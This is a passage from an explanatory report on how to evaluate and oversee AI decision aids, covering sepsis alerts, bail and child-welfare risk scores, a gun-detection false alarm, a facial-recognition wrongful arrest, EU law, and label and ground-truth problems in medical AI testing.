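The measured accuracy of an alert system also depends on what researchers count. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in two ways. They first gave each patient a single result, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every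 true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

The second count is closer to what nurses and doctors experience, because they have to deal with each alert as it arrives. Many hospitals try to reduce this burden by muting further alerts for a patient after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have false alerts early in their stay, and muting after a false alert can suppress the later, correct one.

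A 4% chance of sepsis may still be enough to act on. Under the threshold formula, a quick check of the patient is worthwhile if missing a case is more than 24 times as bad as checking unnecessarily, which it may well be. But the formula treats each alert separately. If a check takes three minutes, staff spend 75 minutes checking patients for each true alert, and that time comes from other patients. Staff may also start to ignore the alerts, which would make a missed case more likely.

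None of these three studies measured whether the model saved lives. In the four-system study, the alerts were already in use, so they may have affected the results. A doctor who receives an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, which suggests that this effect was small. In Boston, staff didn't see the model's scores, which avoided the problem but meant the study couldn't measure how doctors would respond to them.

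### Risk scores in bail decisions

Soon after an arrest, American judges often decide whether to release someone on a promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses the person's age and criminal record to give two ratings from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. It also shows a warning flag for violent crime. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

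The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. Court staff calculated scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 early cases, each with a year of follow-up. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judges' decisions with the recommendations based on the scores.

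| | Without scores (943 cases) | With scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Seeing the scores made judges agree with the recommendation somewhat more often. The share of people released hardly changed, because some decisions became more lenient and others became stricter. Without the scores, judges still agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time, so most of the agreement in the second column doesn't show that they relied on the recommendation.

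It is harder to measure whether decisions improved. A judge can make two mistakes: releasing someone who then commits a crime, and demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The second mistake can't be observed in any single case, because nobody sees what the person would have done if released without bail. Random assignment makes it possible to compare how often that mistake happens with and without scores. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble, so if judges with scores release more of these people without bail, they must be demanding bail from fewer of them.

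In the trial, 52.4% of people in the group without scores were released without bail and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1% in the group with scores. Needless bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share who were released and then committed a crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. These two kinds of error together fell by just under 2 points, but the margin of error is about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement. A trial of this size could have missed a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

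Following the recommendations automatically would probably have been worse. They were for cash bail more often than the judges' decisions were, and for missed court dates and violent crime, following them would have led to significantly more errors than the judges made. This comparison treats unnecessary bail as equally bad as a new crime or a missed court date. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations could be justified if a new crime or a missed court date is considered sufficiently worse than unnecessary bail.

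*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a newer trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. Judges without the scores released 18.3% of people without cash bail, while those with the scores released 23.6%. In more than half of the cases without scores, the judge demanded bail although the PSA would have recommended release. Utah judges therefore had much more room to become lenient than those in Wisconsin. They also had less other information.

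By a rough calculation from the Utah tables, the rate of new arrests over two years was about 16% without the scores and 17% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail does serious harm could reasonably call this an improvement. The researchers warn against using the raw arrest figures to evaluate the judges, since bail may affect whether a person is arrested again.

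Their main objection is that the risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene, while the judge needs to know what difference intervening would make. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would lower the risk to 10% for one and leave it at 40% for the other, perhaps because he would pay and go home the same day. Both would get the same score, even though bail would reduce the risk for only one of them. Bail could even raise the risk for some people, for instance if they lost a job because they spent a few weeks in jail. The researchers propose scores that take account of outcomes under each possible decision, but have not yet built one for courts.

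Judges in Virginia received risk scores at sentencing. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as the designers had hoped. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Utah's 5-point rise in releases may count as modest, but it would mean about 500 more people released without bail each year in a state with 10,000 such cases.

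### Child-welfare workers who saw wrong scores

The judges' independence doesn't show whether they ignored the right scores. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test this with workers on the county's child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the screen labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to reject it.

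For a time, the software wrongly read some facts in the county's records as zero, so some families' scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to change whether the tool labelled a case mandatory.

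Workers paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of the reports that qualified. The overall share investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county had a fixed number of investigators. But workers rejected about a third of the cases their screens labelled mandatory, and 43% of those where the label was wrong.

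The workers were especially good at noticing when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. The investigators who visited the families opened a case in more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, and in only 15% of the others. Workers were less reliable at correcting scores that were too high, and did so mainly at the top of the scale. Some families therefore probably faced investigations they would otherwise have avoided.

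De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several likely reasons for the workers' success. Workers heard the caller's account, which the score did not use. They could also check the county's records, which still held the correct values for facts the tool had read as zero. Perhaps most importantly, they had done the job without a score and knew how to judge a family from these sources. In the experiment on film details, by contrast, participants had little except memory to check the AI's wrong answers against.

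The workers may not have realised that a score was wrong. Anyone who read the records of a family with a serious history would consider the case serious, whatever the score. The result for the child is the same either way, but this protection depends on workers continuing to read the records, which the tool was meant to make less necessary. New workers who have always had a score may never learn to do so, and De-Arteaga and colleagues call for research on this. The study had no randomised comparison, so it can't show which of the likely reasons mattered most.

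Letting people override scores can also do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, which contributed to a wider racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, they found no significant change in the gap between black and white children.

### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

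The hotline workers read a score, compared it with other information and made a decision. When a warning passes through several people, the person who acts on it may never see evidence that the warning was wrong.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. The county's schools use software from Omnilert, which searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. The Banner reports that when the software finds a possible gun, it alerts principals and safety assistants in the building and security staff in the district's central office.

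The system flagged Allen's crisp packet as a possible gun. Staff then reviewed the alert, and this human check worked. Tsui and Sottile, in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, a report for CNN, write that school safety officials quickly determined there was no weapon. Particle News, an aggregator whose account of the district's records is second-hand, gives these times:

| Time | Event |
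|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The system flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 pm | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports it anyway |
| About 7:23 pm | Police arrive |

If these times are right, the cancellation came 11 minutes before the principal's report. Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) attributes what followed to miscommunication among administrators. The Banner reports, from Allen's account, that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him; they found only the chip packet.

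The company and the district both said the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible for the first two minutes, since the system is meant to flag possible threats for people to check, but it poorly describes the whole arrangement, which includes the people who receive the alerts. The district later ordered annual retraining for staff. A report by the state's Inspector General for Education, covered in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, rejected the claim that the system had mistaken the packet for a gun because Allen is black.

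Checking the image before police respond matters because even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose each of the 7,000 cameras raises a false alarm only once in ten years. The district would still get 700 false alarms a year, or about two a day. If the cameras also caught five real guns a year, fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be right. That is enough to justify looking at the image, which takes seconds and harms nobody, but not pointing guns at a teenager, which has a far higher decision threshold. The officers acted without knowing that someone had already looked and found nothing.

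### A face match in North Dakota

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. Police searched for the culprit with facial recognition software, which picked out Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. According to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*, the software was Clearview AI and the picture police searched with came from the fake card. According to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the charging documents her lawyer gave reporters refer instead to the person in surveillance videos.

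By July, a court in Fargo had issued a warrant for Lipps. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after four children, according to her account in WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). Tennessee held her as a fugitive for almost four months, and O'Neal's *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error* reports that she could not get bail. She reached North Dakota at the end of October. Prosecutors dropped the charges after bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the crimes. She had spent more than five months in jail.

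Lipps's supporters say a five-minute conversation with a detective was enough to clear her. Fargo's interim police chief told A&E that "our initial investigation could have been more complete" and that the department had since adopted a formal policy on facial recognition. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that the police did not apologise. It is unclear whether anyone trained to compare faces reviewed the match before police sought the warrant.

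Such a review might not have helped much. Suppose a database holds photographs of 10 million people besides the culprit, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search will then match about 10 innocent people. Even if the culprit is in the database and the software finds her, without other evidence each match has about a 1 in 11 chance of being right. The innocent people it matches will be those who look most like the culprit, so a detective who compares the photographs is likely to see a strong resemblance. Treating that resemblance as confirmation would count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with X-rays.

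Unlike a judgment of resemblance, bank records don't depend on what Lipps looks like. An innocent person in Tennessee who resembles the culprit is no more likely to have been in Fargo than anyone else in the state. Police could have checked her whereabouts before arresting her, when a mistake would have wasted some of their time without harming her.

At each later stage, people had less reason to question the match. The marshals had a warrant, which ordered an arrest without showing how uncertain the match was. The jail in Tennessee received the person as a fugitive. They could all reasonably assume that someone earlier had checked, even if none of them believed facial recognition was infallible.

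According to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, Lipps is at least the ninth American to suffer such a mistake. This count can't be converted into an error rate, because no one has published a reliable total of arrests that began with a face match. Nine wrongful arrests would be almost 1% of 1,000 arrests but about 0.01% of 100,000. The count may also miss other mistakes, because someone without bank records or a lawyer would have found it harder to prove their innocence. The two cases still show how weak evidence can lead to an armed stop or jail, and which checks would have prevented these outcomes.

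### When a score is itself a decision

If everyone who receives a score follows it, it makes little sense to treat the score as mere advice. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

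Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a case about credit scores, a German court found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. It referred the case to the Court of Justice, which held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was made.

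An agency in SCHUFA's position may therefore produce such scores only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards allows them, or the person has given explicit consent. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved. If the score is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that permits scoring must provide the same protections.

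As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and only advice when another does. This fits the evidence from courts and hotlines, where people treated similar scores very differently. But it is hard to tell from records alone how a bank uses a score. A bank that rejects 90% of applicants with low scores may be following the scores, or its staff may be reacting to the same unpaid debts that lowered them. Agreement can occur without any reliance, as when the Wisconsin judges agreed with 70% of recommendations they had never seen. To measure how strongly a lender relies on a score, someone would have to compare the lender's decisions with and without the score.

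### A duty to interpret outputs correctly

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, "correctly interpret" that output, and disregard or override it when necessary. High-risk uses include credit scoring, many uses in policing and courts, and many medical devices.

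These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

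Developers can meet part of this duty fairly easily. A sepsis system could show how many of every 100 local patients with a given score develop sepsis, instead of showing only the score. Developers would need each hospital to count its own results, because figures from Atlanta would mislead a nurse in Michigan.

No display can guarantee that a busy person will interpret every output correctly, and warnings about overreliance are a weak remedy on their own. In the film experiment, people followed wrong answers even when they were paid for accuracy. Allegheny County offers a more promising model, because its workers had information that did not come from the tool, the skill to use that information and permission to disagree with the tool. A regulator could check for all three, and ask how often people override the system and whether they are right when they do.

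For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. If such a rule had applied in Fargo, its value would have depended on the evidence the two people checked. They could both have confirmed the wrong woman if they had only compared the same photographs. Her bank records could have cleared her, even if only one officer had looked at them.

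A correct interpretation also has to reach the people who might act on the output. In Baltimore County, safety staff understood within minutes that the object was not a gun, so they had met any duty to interpret the alert correctly. To protect Allen, the district also needed a rule that a cancellation goes to everyone who received the original alert, and that nobody calls the police about an alert without first checking whether it has been cancelled.

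## How ground truth is established for a particular setting

In Baltimore County, anyone who looked at the image could see that the alert was wrong. Most medical outputs are harder to check. A radiologist who reads a mammogram as normal may not find out for a year whether the patient had cancer, or may never find out because the patient moved away. Yet to calculate any accuracy figure for a tool that reads mammograms, someone must first decide which patients had cancer.

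### Five tools in one hospital

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe how the radiology department of a large American hospital evaluated AI tools in 2019. Over 11 months they observed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, and sat in on 31 evaluation meetings. The managers picked five tools with impressive published scores and tested each on the hospital's own cases, but all five disappointed them.

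| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two senior radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97, by disease | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, by region | Outlines by four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
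| Mammography | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | One radiologist, with biopsy or follow-up for some cases |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | One radiologist for most cases, biopsy or three-month follow-up for the rest |

The scores are AUCs except the brain tool's, which measures how closely the tool's outlines match an expert's. The study describes the hospital's mammography labels in two ways, and one description mentions only the radiologist's reading.

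For the two breast tools, the hospital's labels were weaker than the developers' because a radiologist's reading is an opinion about an image, whereas a biopsy examines the tissue itself. The pilots could therefore have made a good tool look bad. Lebovitz and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the pilots, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disappointment came from the tools and how much from the labels.

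The brain tool's output was plainly wrong, because its outlines included part of the scalp. But when the managers looked at an outline by their own expert, they found patches they couldn't defend, and they disagreed about how to draw it. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one manager said of the department's readings in general.

The managers still decided to explore three of the tools further. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it, and they hoped the bone-age tool would help in a field without an agreed standard. The triage tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a wrong flag would do little harm. The future of the two breast tools was less clear, because the managers couldn't identify a benefit that justified the risk. Their decisions depended on how much harm errors could do and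 how good the alternative was, as they should under the threshold formula, although the managers had no accuracy figure they trusted.

### Answers and the work behind them

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' trouble by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". Know-what is the answer an expert records, such as "malignant". Know-how is the practice she uses to reach that answer, which may include comparing earlier images, reading the patient's history and asking a colleague. Developers train and test their tools on the recorded answers.

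In the mammography research, the radiologists did not look at patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted people and AI to have the same information. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, failing to look at earlier images counts as malpractice in clinical work. The published comparison therefore measured the tool against radiologists working in a way their profession does not allow.

Know-how doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however. The hospital's bone-age specialists were experienced, but their readings varied, and no outside test could show who was right. Where such a test exists, researchers can measure how much a practice improves accuracy. For example, they could have radiologists read mammograms with and without the earlier images and compare both sets of readings with biopsy results.

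A study of one hospital can show in detail how people made the labels for five tools and why those labels were open to doubt, but not how often tools fall short elsewhere. The tools also date from 2019, though more recent evidence suggests that today's models still have limits. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study with 652 physicians in which a modern AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists under realistic conditions.

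### When experts disagree

A photograph of a skin lesion may not contain enough information for anyone to name the disease. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) examined a data set in which dermatologists listed possible diagnoses from 419 conditions. For one lesion, five of six dermatologists listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. Developers normally combine such lists into one label and score the AI against it.

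Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 sets of labels that were all plausible given the doctors' opinions, and scored the AI against each set. In at least a quarter of cases, the top diagnosis was uncertain. One model's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points depending on the set. A developer choosing between two models that differ by 2 points might pick the worse one because of which set of labels they happened to use. The range depends on how reliable the doctors are, which the researchers had to assume.

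Adding more readers can correct for carelessness or inexperience, but it can't add information that the photograph lacks. A biopsy might supply that information, so this kind of doubt differs from interpretive uncertainty.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show what disagreement does to a test. Suppose that a share p of experts gives the majority answer about a case, and that the developers use that answer as the label. Another expert from the same group will match the label with probability p. Over n_1 cases with agreement p_1, n_2 cases with agreement p_2 and so on, her expected accuracy is

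(n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2 + …) / (n_1 + n_2 + …).

Suppose five experts label cases by majority vote, agreeing completely on half and splitting 3–2 on the rest. Another expert will match about 80% of their labels, however skilled she is. Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the label about 95% of the time when the five agreed and 63% when the five split 3–2.

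A weak tool can look as good as an expert on cases where the radiologists who label them disagree. When the five radiologists agreed about whether an X-ray showed a medical device such as a tube, the three other radiologists scored 0.98 on a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms. Two leading AI models scored more than 0.22 lower. When the five split 3–2, the other three radiologists scored only 0.72, and the four AI models tested averaged 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement.

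When two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, one of them is wrong, and a CT scan might show which. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that even a coin flip can't be wrong, because it will match one of the doctors. Its formula predicts agreement with a majority, which is the best available measure only when no better test exists.

Dropping disputed cases changes what the test measures. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* (2025) excluded cases from some of its accuracy figures when six pathologists split evenly on them, which removes cases that doctors find hard. Exclusions can also leave a harder set. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 cases, kept the 318 that three dermatologists all considered clear enough to grade, and then narrowed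 those to the 78 whose labels the researchers could reconstruct. Dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 than about the 240 removed in the last step. A hospital whose patients resemble the excluded cases learns little from either kind of test.

### When a convenient outcome replaces the real one

Experts can agree perfectly on a label that measures the wrong thing. American health systems used an algorithm to find patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, which is easy to read from bills, and the health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how ill the patient was.

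*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs rather than illness, and less money was spent on black patients because access to care was unequal. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

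Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000 because she struggles to get appointments. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower. Checking its calibration would not reveal the problem, because its predictions match the bills. Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem by comparing scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

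The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County also used a child's removal from home as a substitute for ground truth. Removal depends on how officials behave as well as on what happens to the child.

### When earlier decisions hide the outcome

Institutions often learn the outcome only for people they treated in a certain way, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in bail cases, detaining a defendant hides the outcomes that the risk score predicts.

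Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blocked artery. A tool flags 80 of those 100 patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors send every flagged patient for a definitive scan, but only one in ten of the others.

| | Flagged, all scanned | Not flagged | Not flagged, scanned |
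|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 81 |

The tool finds 80 of 100 blocked arteries (80%). The hospital's scan records contain only 82 of those 100, including all 80 that the tool flagged, so it appears to find 98%. The records also overstate its false alarm rate, which appears to be 53% (90 of 171 healthy people) but is actually 10% (90 of 900).

If the doctors chose the one in ten at random, the hospital could count each of those patients as ten and get the correct figures. But they usually choose patients with worrying symptoms, so this correction fails. The same problem affects comparisons between judges and algorithms. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may see information the algorithm never receives. For example, she might release one of two defendants with identical records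 because his employer came to court. We could then infer little from his good behaviour about how the other man would have behaved if released.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes hidden outcomes from outcomes that never occur. An unscanned patient either has a blocked artery or doesn't, and a scan next week could still show which, whereas a rejected loan applicant has no loan to repay, so there is no repayment to observe.

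The second kind of gap can arise when doctors withdraw life support from someone in a coma after a cardiac arrest because recovery seems unlikely. Nobody can then learn whether she would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) found that models can perform about equally well on patients whose outcome is known and still make drastically different predictions for those whose outcome is unknown. Testing the models on patients with known outcomes would give a hospital no reason to prefer one, although the choice could affect who is kept alive.

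### When hospitals define the answer differently

A tool can also fail because two places use different reference standards. Doctors assess bone age by comparing a child's X-ray with an atlas of typical hands, but not all doctors use the same atlas. Epic and the University of Michigan got different results for the same sepsis model partly because they defined a correct prediction differently.

In the chest X-ray pilot, the managers changed the label for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal". Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays show other abnormalities and 60 show only an enlarged heart. A tool that flags only these 260 makes no errors under the developers' definition, but under the hospital's definition 60 of its flags are false and only 77% are correct. The hospital may have had a good reason for the change, since an enlarged heart is often a long-standing condition and the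 tool was meant to find urgent cases. But anyone comparing the pilot's results with the published score would need to know about it.

### How wrong labels change a measured accuracy

Wrong labels affect measured accuracy in a predictable way. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer 95% of the time, and the labels are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the tool's mistakes. The tool matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

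0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

So the tool appears 86% accurate. Even a perfect tool would appear only 90% accurate. If a is the tool's true accuracy and e is the error rate of the labels, we can recover a from the measured accuracy m:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

With m at 86% and e at 10%, this gives 0.76/0.80, or 95%. Someone has to estimate e, for example by comparing a sample of labels with biopsies.

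Label errors matter more when the condition is rare. If 1% of 10,000 people are ill and 10% of labels are wrong, 90 ill people and 990 healthy people will be labelled ill. A perfect tool would flag only the 100 people who are ill. Those 100 include 90 of the 1,080 people labelled ill, so the tool would appear to find only about 8% of cases.

### When the tool and the labels share mistakes

Independent errors make a good tool look worse than it is. Shared errors have the opposite effect, because a tool gets credit for matching a wrong label. Let t be the tool's error rate and b the share of cases in which the tool and the label are both wrong. For yes-or-no answers,

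measured accuracy = 1 − t − e + 2b.

| True accuracy | Labels wrong | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.5% (independent) | 86% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% (independent) | 82% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The tool in the last row reproduces every mistake in the labels, so a hospital that used those labels to compare it with the tool in the first row would buy the worse tool.

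An AI tool can copy doctors' mistakes through training. If the doctors who label the images sometimes make random mistakes, these partly cancel out over many examples. But if they consistently mistake one kind of harmless shadow for cancer, the tool learns to do the same, and testing it on labels from the same doctors will not reveal the error.

Tools and doctors can also make the same mistakes because the same images are hard for both. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five kinds of image model to recognise eight skin conditions. All the models were wrong about 823 of the images, when chance would have produced at most three such images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then judged 190 images the models had got wrong and 80 they had got right. The dermatologists' diagnoses matched the labels 29.6% of the time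 on the images the models had got wrong and 66.2% of the time on the others.

Wrong labels probably don't explain why the models failed on the hard images. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels that the researchers could trace for these images. Blurred photographs explain part of the difficulty. If dermatologists had instead labeled the images by looking at the same photographs, many of the wrong labels would have been on images that the models also got wrong.

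Agreement between AI models is no substitute for a reference standard. In *From ABCD to AI* (2026), Gemini 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all classified the same 20 malignant lesions as benign, 40% of the malignant cases. A hospital that used the models' majority answer as ground truth would have recorded all 20 errors as correct classifications.

A good reference standard should therefore use information that the tool did not have. A biopsy provides that information for a mammogram, as bank records did for the face match in Fargo.

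### Testing a tool before relying on it

These failures suggest how a hospital could test a tool before relying on it. Suppose a hospital is considering software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, and 2% show a collapsed lung.

The hospital first defines the outcome precisely, for example "a collapsed lung that needs treatment today". This takes a few meetings, which may expose disagreements the staff had not noticed. The outcome should be a fact about the patient, rather than whether her treatment went well, because, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out, a good decision can have a bad outcome.

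The hospital then chooses a reference standard. CT scans would be best, but scanning thousands of healthy people would be expensive and expose them to radiation. A panel of X-ray readers is cheaper. One reader who wrongly sees a collapsed lung in 1% of healthy X-rays would add 98 false cases to every 200 real ones. Taking the majority opinion of three such readers would add only about three false cases, if their mistakes were independent. The hospital can reserve CT scans for cases where the panel disagrees.

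The readers should label the X-rays before they see the tool's output, since it could bias their labels towards it. They should also have the earlier images and notes that they would use in practice. To find 200 collapsed lungs, they would have to label about 10,000 X-rays. If three readers each spent two minutes on every X-ray, they would need about 1,000 hours in total.

Meanwhile, the tool runs silently, processing new X-rays without showing its output to the staff treating the patients. Collecting 10,000 X-rays would take about ten weeks, during which patients get no benefit from the tool. If it flags a collapsed lung that the doctors have missed, withholding the flag could kill the patient, so someone outside the ward has to review the flags and phone the staff when necessary. After switching the tool on, the hospital also has to study how staff respond to it.

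The hospital should report results as ranges. If the tool finds 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs, the measured rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. To save time, the hospital could label only the 500 X-rays that the tool flagged and a random 1,000 of the other 9,500, which would take the panel 150 hours. But if the tool missed 20 collapsed lungs, the random sample would contain about two of them. The hospital could then conclude only that the tool finds between 72% and 99% of collapsed lungs. These intervals account for chance in which X-rays were chosen but not for wrong labels, so the hospital should also recalculate the results using each reader's labels separately.

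The next step is to set the decision threshold by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed case. Putting a healthy patient's X-ray first delays everyone else by only a few minutes, so the threshold can be low if the readers can cope with the number of flags. Before the threshold is set, the scores may need to be corrected for the local base rate or recalibrated on local cases. *Closing the AI generalisation gap* (2025) used 20% of the cases from a new site to recalibrate a skin-disease model. Cases used for recalibration can't also provide a fair test of the result, so fewer are left for testing.

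The hospital then monitors the tool. One reader could recheck 100 random X-rays a month in under four hours, but only about two of them would show a collapsed lung, too few to show whether the tool had begun to miss more of them. The hospital would learn more by looking for patients who came back with a collapsed lung after the tool had passed their X-ray. It can also keep the original labelled X-rays and rerun the tool on them whenever the supplier updates the software, which takes almost no extra work because the labels already exist.

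A small clinic can't afford all of this. It could share a panel with similar clinics, or use the tool only where a wrong output does little harm, as the American hospital did when it went ahead with triage.

### When the truth arrives late or never

Intelligence agencies often can't establish ground truth by waiting to see what happens. An analyst may never learn what an enemy commander intended, and if a warning leads the army to reinforce a border, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

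Krohley (2025) argues in *Anchoring Intelligence* that the American military needs more direct observation by people on the ground. Its AI systems draw heavily on social media and online news, and other governments can now use AI to fill those sources with invented people, articles and satellite images. Krohley wants software to detect the fakes, and he also wants soldiers and academics in the field to write regular, structured analyses that feed into the military's systems. At present, he says, the military treats soldiers as data collectors and doesn't trust them to interpret what they see.

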